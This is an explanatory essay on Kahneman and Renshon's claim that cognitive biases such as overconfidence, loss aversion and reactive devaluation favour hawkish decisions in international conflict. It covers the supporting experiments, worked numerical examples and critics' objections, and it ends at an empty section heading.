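# "Why Hawks Win": Kahneman and Renshon's claim that cognitive biases favour conflict

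## The claim, and the misjudgments that help conflicts start

Hawkish biases are errors of judgment that make suspicion, aggression or a refusal to concede more likely than an objective observer would think right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon put the idea forward in "Why Hawks Win", published in the January/February 2007 issue of *Foreign Policy*. They imagined a national leader in a crisis who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. The hawk favours force and threats, and sees little but hostility in the adversary. The dove doubts that force will work and looks for openings for talks. Kahneman and Renshon argued that the leader will tend to find the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be, and that wars therefore start more easily and last longer than they should.

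Kahneman and Renshon use "cognitive bias" to mean an error that is more likely in one direction than in the other. Drivers who misjudge their own skill mostly overrate it, so the error is a bias and not noise. Their judgments can be checked against a fact, but judgments in a crisis often can't, so Kahneman and Renshon judge by the standard of an objective observer who knows the situation well but has no stake in it. They admit that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, and that hindsight makes it too easy to find flaws in decisions that ended badly.

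The claim softened over time. In 2007 Kahneman and Renshon wrote that they had listed the biases found in forty years of research and that "All the biases in our list favor hawks." *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009), a chapter in a book on threat inflation in American foreign policy, qualified this to "almost without exception". By the end of the chapter, they called the pattern a chance observation for which they had found no deep reason, and they declined to present it as a "general and exceptionless claim". They also no longer aimed to predict what leaders will do. Instead, they offered the biases as patterns that a historian might learn to recognise, much as a histologist learns to recognise cancer cells on a slide. In a 2017 chapter they restated their core claim that the biases psychologists have recently uncovered favour hawkish decisions in conflicts. Renshon never thought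 that biases were the main cause of war. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Willing to War*, that "cognitive biases don't decide. People decide," and that beliefs, ideology and material constraints matter a great deal.

The 2009 chapter covers seven biases. Three do most of their harm before fighting starts: positive illusions (overrating one's abilities, control over events and chances of success), the fundamental attribution error (explaining what others do too much by their character and too little by their situation) and the illusion of transparency (overestimating how clearly others can see one's intentions). The other four are loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), risk seeking in losses (preferring a gamble to a certain loss), pseudo-certainty (treating an outcome as certain when it depends on an earlier, uncertain event) and reactive devaluation (rating a proposal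 lower because an adversary made it).

Kahneman and Renshon grant that a leader may reasonably demand far more than a 50-50 chance of being right before he accepts a dangerous adversary's promises. How much more depends on what he stands to gain or lose. Suppose that he gains B by trusting an honest rival, loses C by trusting one who cheats, and leaves things as they are by refusing. If p is the probability that the rival is honest, trusting him is better on average only when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the threshold is 90%, so a leader who puts the chance of honesty at 85% is prudent to refuse. Kahneman and Renshon's claim is about a leader who puts the chance at 80% when an objective observer with the same evidence would say 95%. He also refuses, and the two refusals look the same from the outside, which is one reason the claim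 is hard to test on historical cases.

### Positive illusions

Psychologists group three tendencies under this name. People overrate their own abilities. In one survey of university professors, 94% thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. (Kahneman and Renshon call this a statistical impossibility, which is true only if the average is the median.) People are also too optimistic about their own future. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but about a third succeed. And people overestimate their control over events. In experiments, people who were given a button and told to make a particular colour appear on a screen came to believe they had substantial control, even when a computer determined the colours. People will also bet more on a die if they roll it themselves. Stress strengthens the preference for strategies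 that give a feeling of control, even when they lead to worse results.

In a contest, the illusion of control leads each side to think that the outcome depends mostly on its own actions and to forget that the other side is also planning, so both can expect to win. Kahneman and Renshon adopt the political scientist Dominic Johnson's rule that wars generally occur when the two sides' estimates of their chances of victory add up to more than 100%. The exceptions are the rare cases in which one side fights for honour or ideology knowing that it will lose.

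The rule has a limit, because war brings losses that a settlement would avoid. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would inflict losses of 10 on each, whoever wins. If one puts its chance of winning at 70% and the other at 60%, they expect 60 and 50 from fighting. No division of the territory can satisfy both, since together they want 110. With estimates of 60% and 40%, they would expect 50 and 30, leaving 20 to bargain over. If each put its chances at 55%, the estimates would still sum to more than 100%, but a deal would be possible because each would expect only 45 from war. Optimism rules out a settlement only when it raises the two sides' combined expectations by more than their combined losses from fighting, so a more terrible war takes more optimism.

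The most direct experimental evidence in the 2009 chapter comes from a wargame that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues ran in 2006. They recruited students and others from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and asked them to rank themselves against the other players before the game. Each player then ran a fictional country for six rounds, choosing in each round whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and how to divide the country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. The experimenters paid the players and promised a bonus for winning. No single strategy was best, so aggressive players had no built-in advantage. Players were generally too optimistic about how they would do, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident.

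That fits the hypothesis, but the effect was statistically significant only for men. The experimenters also measured confidence rather than manipulating it, so some other trait may have produced both the high self-ranking and the attack. The result is rather weak support for a bias "built into the fabric of the human mind", as the 2007 article puts it. Culture also seems to matter. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians.

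The 2007 article's historical evidence consists of examples. Supporters of the Iraq war predicted a "cakewalk". Washington society treated the first major battle of the American Civil War as an outing. Before the First World War, almost every decision maker forecast a fairly quick and easy victory for his own side. These are all wars that happened, and judging how much optimism contributes would also require looking at crises in which optimistic generals lost the argument. Kahneman and Renshon concede that the bias can also favour peace, since leaders in a tense situation may be too optimistic about reaching a settlement. They add that optimism does not necessarily help once talks begin, because overconfident negotiators in one experiment conceded less and reached deadlock more often than realistic ones.

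By far the largest body of evidence on whether professionals share the amateurs' failings is in the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four advanced military colleges, and collected 63,130 judgments. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

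Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities the official stated and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.250. The officials' average score was 0.280. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but they were so overconfident that, on average, they scored worse than if they had always answered "50%". Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

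Overconfidence of this kind does not in itself favour hawks, since an official can be just as overconfident that a ceasefire will hold. Another experiment bears more directly on the claim. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should sum to 100%, but across 280 questions they summed to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, so they lean towards whatever hypothesis they are given. Friedman suggests that this may be behind both threat inflation and the mutual optimism that precedes wars. If so, the effect depends on which question an adviser asks. Asking whether Iraq is building a bomb makes officials a little more likely to believe that it is, while asking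 whether Iraq would keep an agreement makes them a little more likely to believe that it would. The bias favours hawks on balance only if crises mostly raise questions of the first kind, which is plausible but which Friedman did not test.

Friedman's surveys measured quick intuitions rather than considered analysis. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian government analysts and found them systematically underconfident. So a leader who relies on finished intelligence reports may be too cautious, while one who relies on his own instincts may not be cautious enough. Friedman's example of relying on instinct is the George W. Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

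### The fundamental attribution error

Before a war, people misread their adversaries as well as overrating themselves. The classic experiment on this kind of misreading dates from 1967, when Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students short essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some readers that the writers had chosen their position freely, and others that the writers had no choice. The readers then estimated what each writer really thought of Castro. Even those who knew that the writer had no choice tended to take a pro-Castro essay as a sign of pro-Castro views. Jones and Harris concluded that people explain behaviour by the person's character and neglect the pressure of the situation, even when that pressure is a direct instruction. Ten years later Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

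When a rival moves troops to the border, he may be planning an attack, or he may be responding to one's own manoeuvres or playing to opinion at home. Reassurance might calm him if he is responding to pressure, but it will be wasted if he is hostile by nature. A leader who puts too much weight on the rival's character will therefore listen to the adviser who calls reassurance useless. Yet the same leader will explain his own troop movements as something the other side forced on him. The rival's government reasons in the same way. According to Kahneman and Renshon, the leaders of every country about to fight in the First World War saw themselves as significantly less hostile than their adversaries.

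Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and friendly ones to circumstances. A hawk who reasons this way sees a concession only as evidence that pressure works, and so can take either concession or resistance as confirmation of hawkish views.

The reversal suggests that people protect their existing opinion of someone. In laboratory studies too, people attribute the good deeds of those they like to character and excuse the bad ones. The bias therefore encourages hawkish views of a country people already distrust and lenient views of one they still have some sympathy for. Kahneman and Renshon themselves note that too many politicians in the 1930s excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles, when paying a little more attention to his character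 would have served them better.

Many later experimenters have reproduced the basic result of the Castro experiment in a variety of social situations. Klein and colleagues successfully replicated a related essay study in 2018 as part of the large replication project Many Labs 2, according to the entry on *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* in FORRT's replication atlas. The dispute is about whether the tendency, more neutrally called "correspondence bias", is an error. In *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that psychologists have been comparing people with the wrong standard. They argue that readers should ignore the essay when judging the writer's views only if the instruction would have made anyone write it, and that real instructions are weaker than that. In one study, fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write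 in support of a controversial school policy.

Suppose 100 students, half of whom support a policy, are all told to write in its favour, and that all 50 supporters and 20 of the 50 opponents do so. Of the 70 essays, 50 come from supporters, so a reader who knows about the instruction is still right to raise his estimate of the chance that a given writer supports the policy from 50% to 71%. Walker and colleagues generalise this with a model in which the push from the situation and the push from a person's disposition add up (as log odds) to give the probability that the person acts. Unless the situation completely determines the act, the act gives some information about the person. They also cite a 1995 rerun of the Castro study, in which Morris and Larrick asked participants how likely an opponent of Castro would be to comply. The participants' judgments of the writers were consistent with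 their answers.

This matters for Kahneman and Renshon because their definition of a bias requires a departure from what an objective observer would conclude, and the essay experiment may not contain one. The Middle Eastern interviews are open to a similar reply, since someone with good grounds for thinking a rival hostile *should* look for outside pressure when the rival does something friendly. How much of the hawkish effect remains depends on how good those grounds were. A leader who starts out too suspicious will stay suspicious for a long time even if he updates sensibly, but the error is then in his initial belief, which the essay experiment does not test.

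### The illusion of transparency

People also overestimate how well others can tell what they think and feel. They know that others can't read their minds, but they don't allow enough for it. In experiments by Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and others, liars in a truth-telling game overestimated how easily others could spot their lies, and witnesses to a staged emergency believed that their concern was obvious when it was not. Negotiators likewise thought that the other side understood their preferences better than it did.

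A government with peaceful intentions may not bother to explain them. It takes a step it knows to be defensive, assumes the other side knows this too, and offers no reassurance. The other side sees a threat and responds to it. The first government then makes the attribution error. Because it believes its own innocence is obvious, it can explain the response only as hostility.

Kahneman and Renshon use the Korean War as their example. In October 1950 American-led United Nations forces were advancing rapidly north towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. China had warned that it would intervene if any forces other than South Korean ones crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was sure the Chinese could see that the UN forces meant them no harm. China sent in almost 800,000 troops and at one point drove the American and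 South Korean forces well south of Seoul. The American government took the intervention as proof that China was fundamentally hostile to the United States. Some historians now think the Chinese leaders may really have believed the advance threatened their regime.

The case fits the theory well, but the evidence for what Acheson believed comes from his memoirs, and a statesman looking back on a disaster has reason to say that nobody could have doubted his good intentions. A government may also ignore a warning because it thinks it is a bluff, which is a mistake unrelated to transparency. Of the three biases, this one has the least direct evidence from international politics, though the mechanism is plausible.

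### Whether it helps to know

Warning people about these errors has had mixed results. Renshon described two experiments to Harvard Magazine. In a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School, participants who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than those who had not. In the other experiment, making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made the error worse. The 2009 chapter similarly reports that students who had studied the attribution error still neglected the effect of people's situations on their behaviour. One possible reason is that thinking more about an adversary's mind gives people more material for suspicion. The chapter describes how players of a computer game grew more suspicious of their partners after Roderick Kramer asked them to spend several minutes thinking about the other players' motives and strategies.

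Overconfidence is easier to treat, perhaps because people only have to be less sure of whatever they think. Friedman gave a random subset of his officials a short text, taking two minutes to read on average, which explained that earlier participants had been far too certain. Their average Brier score was better than that of the other officials (0.274 against 0.291), and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. It was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

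Such training would not necessarily help doves either. Friedman advises officials who think something likely to treat its probability as closer to 60% than to 90%. A leader who applied this advice to a general's promise of an easy victory would start fewer wars. But if he also applied it to his own belief that a rival is honest, and needed to be 90% sure before trusting the rival, he would hardly ever sign an agreement.

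## The biases that block concessions and prolong wars

Every agreement requires a leader to give something up, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. This idea comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, which Kahneman published with the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now. Economists had usually assumed that people judge an outcome by where it leaves them, such as their total wealth. Prospect theory also holds that each further dollar won or lost matters a little less than the one before, so going from a $900 loss to a $1,000 loss hurts less than going from nothing to a $100 loss.

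In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to estimate how people value gains and losses. By their median estimates, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain.

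### Loss aversion

The standard demonstration involves coffee mugs. At Simon Fraser University, experimenters gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Other students had no mug and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, so they faced the same choice. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that the median owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12. The 2009 chapter gives the choosers' figure as $3.50, but the original 1990 report, *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, shows that this figure comes from a second run at another university, where owners asked for $7.00, twice as much.

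Owning a thing seems to make it more painful to give up, without making people like it more. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, students who had just received a pen rated it no more attractive than other students did, but 56% of them kept it when offered two chocolate bars instead. Only 24% of the other students chose the pen over the chocolate.

In a negotiation, each side counts its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. Suppose two countries consider scrapping a tenth of their missiles each, and each would objectively gain as much safety from its rival's cut as it would lose from its own. The swap would leave both equally safe (−1 + 1 = 0), and the money saved would make it worth doing. But if losses count twice as much as gains, the swap feels like a net loss to each side (−2 + 1 = −1), and both refuse unless the savings make up the difference.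 Kahneman and Renshon call this concession aversion. Fear of regret makes it worse, because it is especially galling to have trusted an opponent who then cheats.

Loss aversion can also leave both sides feeling that the same piece of land is theirs to lose. People adjust to gains almost at once, as the students in the mug experiments did after owning their mugs for only minutes. Kahneman and Renshon argue that people adjust to losses more slowly. So if country B captures a territory from country A, B soon regards it as its own and will make large sacrifices to keep it, while A still judges its position against the time when it held the land. The evidence for slow adjustment to losses is thinner. The passage of *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* that they cite for it describes only how quickly people adjust to gains.

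Loss aversion doesn't apply to things people hold in order to trade them. In an experiment at Cornell University, students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for set amounts of cash, and the number of trades was almost exactly what economic theory predicts. When the same students then traded mugs, theory predicted 11 trades each time, but there were never more than four. A government that takes territory as a bargaining chip should therefore find it fairly easy to hand back. But it has a reason to hide this, because an opponent will offer more for a concession that looks painful.

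Researchers still disagree about how much more losses weigh than gains. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Two earlier, smaller meta-analyses found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, and the other found 1.31 across 17 studies of lotteries with monetary gains and losses. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that a loss has about 2.5 times the impact of an equal gain, which is higher than any of these meta-analyses found.

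The size of the loss-aversion coefficient matters because most agreements are not exchanges of equal value. Suppose a treaty requires each side to give up something worth 10 in return for something worth 15. With a coefficient of 1.955, the loss feels like 19.55 and both sides refuse, but with a coefficient of 1.31 it feels like 13.1 and both sign. So concession aversion could block many good agreements or only those whose benefits barely exceed the losses. Experience may also weaken it. The economist John List found that people who had traded a lot of sports memorabilia showed much less of the endowment effect, and career diplomats may resemble those traders more than they resemble students who have just been given mugs.

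Loss aversion can also help doves. *Overcoming Psychological Barriers to Peaceful Conflict Resolution* describes experiments in which Israeli Jews read about what they stood to lose if the conflict with the Palestinians continued. They became more willing to support compromises than people who read neutral information or about what peace might bring. A concession is usually the most visible loss in a negotiation, which gives hawks an advantage, but doves can reduce that advantage by talking about the losses that more fighting would bring.

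### Risk seeking in losses

Most people who must choose between a sure loss of $900 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, although the average loss is $900 either way. They do so partly because the last $100 of a large loss adds little to the pain. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, losing $900 feels 91.1% as bad as losing $1,000 (0.9^0.88 = 0.911). If people weighted probabilities correctly, the gamble would feel 90% as bad as losing $1,000 for certain, so they would prefer the gamble only slightly.

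People prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $900 mainly because they give certain outcomes extra weight compared with likely ones. Kahneman and Renshon illustrate this with Russian roulette. Most people feel they should pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number from four to three, though both cut the chance of death equally. Tversky and Kahneman used the formula w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ) for the weight that people give to a loss with probability p, and estimated δ at 0.69. A 90% chance then gets a weight of only 0.775, so the gamble feels 77.5% as bad as losing $1,000 for certain, while the sure loss of $900 feels 91.1% as bad. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because both options are losses and its multiplier of 2.25 cancels out.

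By these estimates, the gamble is about as bad as a sure loss of $750, so a typical person would refuse to pay $800 to escape it. The students' answers were similar. At the median, a 90% chance of losing $200 was equivalent to a sure loss of $155, although the average loss from the gamble was $180.

Twenty-five students are a small sample, but much larger samples show the same pattern. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. By their averages, the sure loss of $900 feels about 93% as bad as losing $1,000, and the gamble about 80% as bad, so the typical person still gambles. But results vary widely between studies, and the design differences the team recorded explain only about a fifth of the variation in people's sensitivity to probabilities. The team also discusses evidence that people weight probabilities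 oddly because probabilities are hard to think about, not because people have a taste for risk. In one experiment, the odd weighting disappeared when people who already knew a gamble's odds also saw sample outcomes. If the same is true of leaders, how their staff present the options could matter a good deal.

A country losing a war faces the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten provinces are at stake. If the losing side fights on, it has a 90% chance of losing all ten and a 10% chance of keeping them all. Leaving aside the lives and money lost in further fighting, an objective observer would advise it to accept any settlement that gave up fewer than nine. Leaders who weighed losses as the 1992 students did would refuse to give up more than about seven and a half.

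That alone need not prolong the war, because the winner has biases too. People are cautious about gains, and most prefer a sure $850 to a 90% chance of $1,000. If the winner thinks of the provinces as gains, the 1992 estimates imply that it would settle for about 6.8 of them, so a deal at seven would suit both sides. But if it already occupies all ten and has come to see them as its own, it sees handing any back as a loss. It would then return only about 1.3 provinces to remove its 10% chance of losing everything, so it would insist on keeping at least 8.7. No deal is then possible unless further fighting would do enough harm to close the gap. In this example, the war drags on both because the loser is willing to gamble and because the winner sees the provinces as its own.

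Leaders may also fight on for reasons that involve no bias. A president who will lose office whether he surrenders today or is defeated next year gives up nothing by continuing, so even a 5% chance of victory makes fighting on rational for him, though it is terrible for his country. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge this personal incentive but argue that it isn't a full explanation, since followers often support a lost cause although they are likely to suffer for it. They also link the gambling to "escalation of commitment", the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing project, which is stronger when the person who made the original decision is still in charge. Either bias or personal incentive could explain that finding, because the original decision maker has the most to lose personally from admitting failure.

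Others fight because they think it is wrong to stop. Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told interviewers in 2009 that fighting was a sacred duty and that they should not ask him for a political solution. *What Sustains Wars*, which quotes him, argues from behavioural and brain studies that calculations of costs and benefits can't fully explain the most committed fighters, and that attempts to buy them off could backfire. Prospect theory explains little about such people because it assumes that they compare outcomes.

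### Pseudo-certainty

The extra weight people give to certainty also distorts decisions that unfold in stages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game started, players had to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 for the second stage. Most of them (74%) chose the sure $30. When they were instead offered a plain choice with the same overall odds, between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% preferred the chance of $45.

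These are the same choice. Players reach the second stage only a quarter of the time, so an 80% chance of $45 at that stage is a 20% chance overall, and the "sure" $30 is a 25% chance. People seem to reason as if they had already passed the first stage.

Kahneman and Renshon apply this to the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in the Six-Day War of 1967. Holding it gave Israel strategic depth by keeping Arab armies from massing near its border. Yigal Allon, then deputy prime minister and foreign minister, called it "critical to Israeli defense" in 1976. Israel agreed to return it in the Camp David Accords of 1978, over stubborn opposition from hawks who nearly won the argument. The hawks had a strong point that Israel would certainly be better off with the Sinai in a war, but the land had that value only if war came, and returning it might make war less likely.

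The risk that matters is the chance of being defeated at all:

P(defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat if war)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the Sinai means a 50% chance of another war and a 20% chance of losing that war if it happens. The overall risk of defeat is 10%. If returning the land doubles the chance of losing a war to 40% but cuts the chance of war to 10%, the overall risk falls to 4%. A hawk who looks only at the chance of losing a war sees the danger double, even though the overall risk has fallen by more than half. Returning the land reduces the risk of defeat if it cuts the chance of war by a larger factor than it raises the chance of losing one. With these numbers, the chance of war would have to fall below 25%.

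This describes a mistake the hawks could have made, without showing that they made it. Egypt had attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai as recently as 1973, so an unbiased Israeli could have thought another war likely with or without a treaty. Kahneman and Renshon reply that decades of peace "strongly suggest" that the hawks were wrong. The peace is evidence that the treaty worked, though a risky decision can also turn out well by luck. Demonstrating pseudo-certainty would require historical evidence that the hawks never seriously estimated how the treaty would change the chance of war.

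Doves can make the same mistake. Someone who argues that a country will be safe once its rival has disarmed treats that safety as certain and ignores the first stage, in which the rival may cheat. The error favours hawks when the uncertain first stage is instead the outbreak of war.

### Reactive devaluation

Even a good offer can fail because of who makes it. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for large cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80% among those told that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those told that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

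Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found reactive devaluation in an active conflict. They showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli government peace plan, and participants rated it lower when told it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it. The effect also appeared within one side, as Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians. Israeli Arabs thought the same proposal was relatively bad for the Palestinians and good for Israel. A third study explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who they think wrote them. Group experiments from 2022 gave more mixed results.

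Some discounting of a rival's proposal is sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) notes that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. Suppose nine in ten plans from a neutral mediator would be good for one's own side, but only six in ten plans from the rival would be. A leader who can't judge the terms himself should then be warier of the rival's plan. He has less reason for wariness once his own experts have checked the maps and missile counts and found no trap, because he then depends less on who proposed the plan to judge its terms.

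Distrust of a rival's promises doesn't justify valuing a plan less because the rival wrote it. A rival who means to cheat can cheat on a mediator's plan as easily as on his own, and may well be more likely to keep to terms he proposed himself.

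## Objections to the claim, and the experiments that test it

### Whether the biases are useful

A false belief can still help the person who holds it. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in the blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* (2007) and then in a letter that *Foreign Policy* invited him to write. He argued that most biases evolved because they gave people an advantage. The best salespeople believe in their product whatever its quality, and the best lawyers believe that their guilty clients are innocent. Overconfidence signals ability and resolve, so a rival may give way to a confident country without a fight. Nations might therefore be better off biased, and Hanson thought that until we know whether they are too biased or not biased enough, we can't say that hawks are more persuasive than they should be.

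Kahneman and Renshon replied that human minds evolved in the Pleistocene, when people lived in bands of fewer than 100. Even if evolution had produced the right level of aggression towards other small bands, they saw no reason to expect it to be right in an age of ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons.

A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose that standing firm makes a rival back down 95% of the time and leads to a fight the other 5%, and that winning the dispute is worth 10. Standing firm is then worthwhile on average if the loss from a fight is less than 190 (0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190). The loss from a skirmish between two bands might be smaller than that, but the loss from a nuclear war would be vastly greater. Confidence also wins disputes only against less confident rivals, because neither side backs down if both are equally sure of themselves.

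In *Disagreement Case Study*, Hanson complained that Kahneman and Renshon had misread his letter, which said that biases are not perfectly suited to every situation. He was right about that, but he was less sure of his case than he sounded in the letter. He put about 50% on Kahneman and Renshon having good reasons to think the hawkish bias is mostly error. He put about 25% on the bias helping the group, in this case the nation, and about 25% on it helping only the individual, whose companions take hawkish talk as a sign of loyalty.

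The two sides also used different standards. Kahneman and Renshon treat a bias as a mistake about the facts, while Hanson asks whether the mistake is useful. A general's forecast of an easy victory can be far too optimistic even if his confidence frightens the enemy, and a leader deciding whether to start a war needs to know the real odds.

Dominic Johnson made the fullest case for useful biases in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020). Kahneman and Renshon had taken their rule about optimism and war from his earlier work. Johnson argues that overconfidence, the fundamental attribution error and favouritism towards one's own group can give states an advantage in the right circumstances. One of his examples is George Washington, who kept fighting the British when his prospects looked poor. American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, a reply to the 2007 article, makes a similar point about June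 1940, when a rational calculation of Britain's chances would have led it to make peace with Hitler. These examples have the same weakness as Kahneman and Renshon's own, because people mostly forget those who defied the odds and lost.

There is better evidence that hawkish reactions come quickly. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) asked American adults to respond to a foreign policy challenge. Those who had to answer fast chose more forceful and less cooperative responses than those who had to think first. In a separate survey, people who relied more on intuition were more likely to believe that a country must show resolve and that one foreign policy loss leads to another. They also found that in American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, words suggesting intuition were more closely associated with the language of deterrence, and words suggesting deliberation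 with the language of cooperation.

Rathbun and colleagues explain this with evolution. Someone who visibly weighs the costs of hitting back looks easy to push around, so unthinking retaliation would have deterred attackers. Evolution may explain how the reaction arose, but the experiment doesn't show that it is still beneficial. Thinking also doesn't always make people more peaceful, since it made Kramer's players more suspicious. The effect may depend on whether people spend the time looking for a way out of the conflict or for signs of treachery.

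### Whether the list is one-sided

In *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the economist Bryan Caplan thought the 2009 chapter a big improvement on the article, but he also wanted Kahneman and Renshon to ask whether each bias on their list could favour doves, and whether it does. He described himself as probably much more dovish than either of them. He worried that behavioural economists don't look hard enough for places where their psychology conflicts with their politics.

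Whether loss aversion favours hawks or doves depends on the choice a leader faces. It makes leaders reluctant to give up territory in negotiations, which favours hawks, but it should also make them reluctant to risk territory in a war of conquest, which favours doves. Suppose a country at peace has a 60% chance of winning land worth 100 and a 40% chance of losing land worth 100. Leaving aside the cost of the fighting, it would gain 20 on average. But if its leader weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the war feels like a loss of 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), and the leader doesn't start it.

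The political scientist Eric Grynaviski goes further in *Constructive Illusions* (2014), arguing that misperception can produce cooperation. His main case is the détente between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Each side wrongly believed that the other shared its understanding of their agreements, and they might not have agreed at all if they had understood each other better. This mistake is close to the illusion of transparency, which Kahneman and Renshon treat as a cause of war. But a government that thinks its intentions are obvious may also sign a treaty without arguing over every clause. Kahneman and Renshon could answer that such agreements lead to disputes later, when each side accuses the other of breaking a promise the other never thought it had made. But a few years of cooperation may be worth having even if disputes follow.

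The 1930s are the most serious historical counterexample. Kahneman and Renshon concede that politicians were too ready to excuse Hitler's behaviour, but American Heritage argues that they pass over it too quickly. Between 1936 and 1939 British and French generals badly underestimated their chances against Germany, and statesmen were eager to listen to them. So the leaders of two great powers were too pessimistic about war and too trusting of an adversary, the reverse of what the theory predicts on both counts. The magazine blames the doves for about 50 million deaths, which assumes that an earlier stand would have prevented the war or won it with far fewer deaths. Nobody can know that, but the case still contradicts the 2007 article's statement that optimistic generals can be found before every conflict, usually on both sides.

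Pessimism does not always favour peace, either. The same article argues that George McClellan, a Union general who repeatedly overestimated the enemy's strength, may have prolonged the American Civil War through his caution.

Kahneman and Renshon answer such cases by saying that their claim is about a tendency. In the 2009 chapter they say only that the biases make hawkish decisions more frequent, so one enormous exception doesn't refute the claim. For the same reason, a few disastrous wars can't establish it.

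The list of biases cannot by itself show that biases favour hawks overall. If each bias were equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all seven would favour hawks would be only 1 in 128, but this is strong evidence of a pattern only if the biases are independent and nobody picked them with the conclusion in mind. Loss aversion, risk seeking in losses and pseudo-certainty all come from prospect theory, and Kahneman and Renshon drew up the list themselves. Counting biases also ignores their size. If six biases each raised the chance of an unnecessary war by one percentage point and a seventh lowered it by ten, the overall effect would be dovish. The balance also depends on how often leaders face each kind of choice, since loss aversion can push either way.

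To find the net direction of the biases, researchers would have to watch people make whole decisions, with all their biases at work, and compare the results with what an objective observer would choose. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments they rely on didn't involve conflict. They leave it to historians to check the biases against records of what leaders believed, wanted and feared at the time.

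### Other reasons for hawks to win

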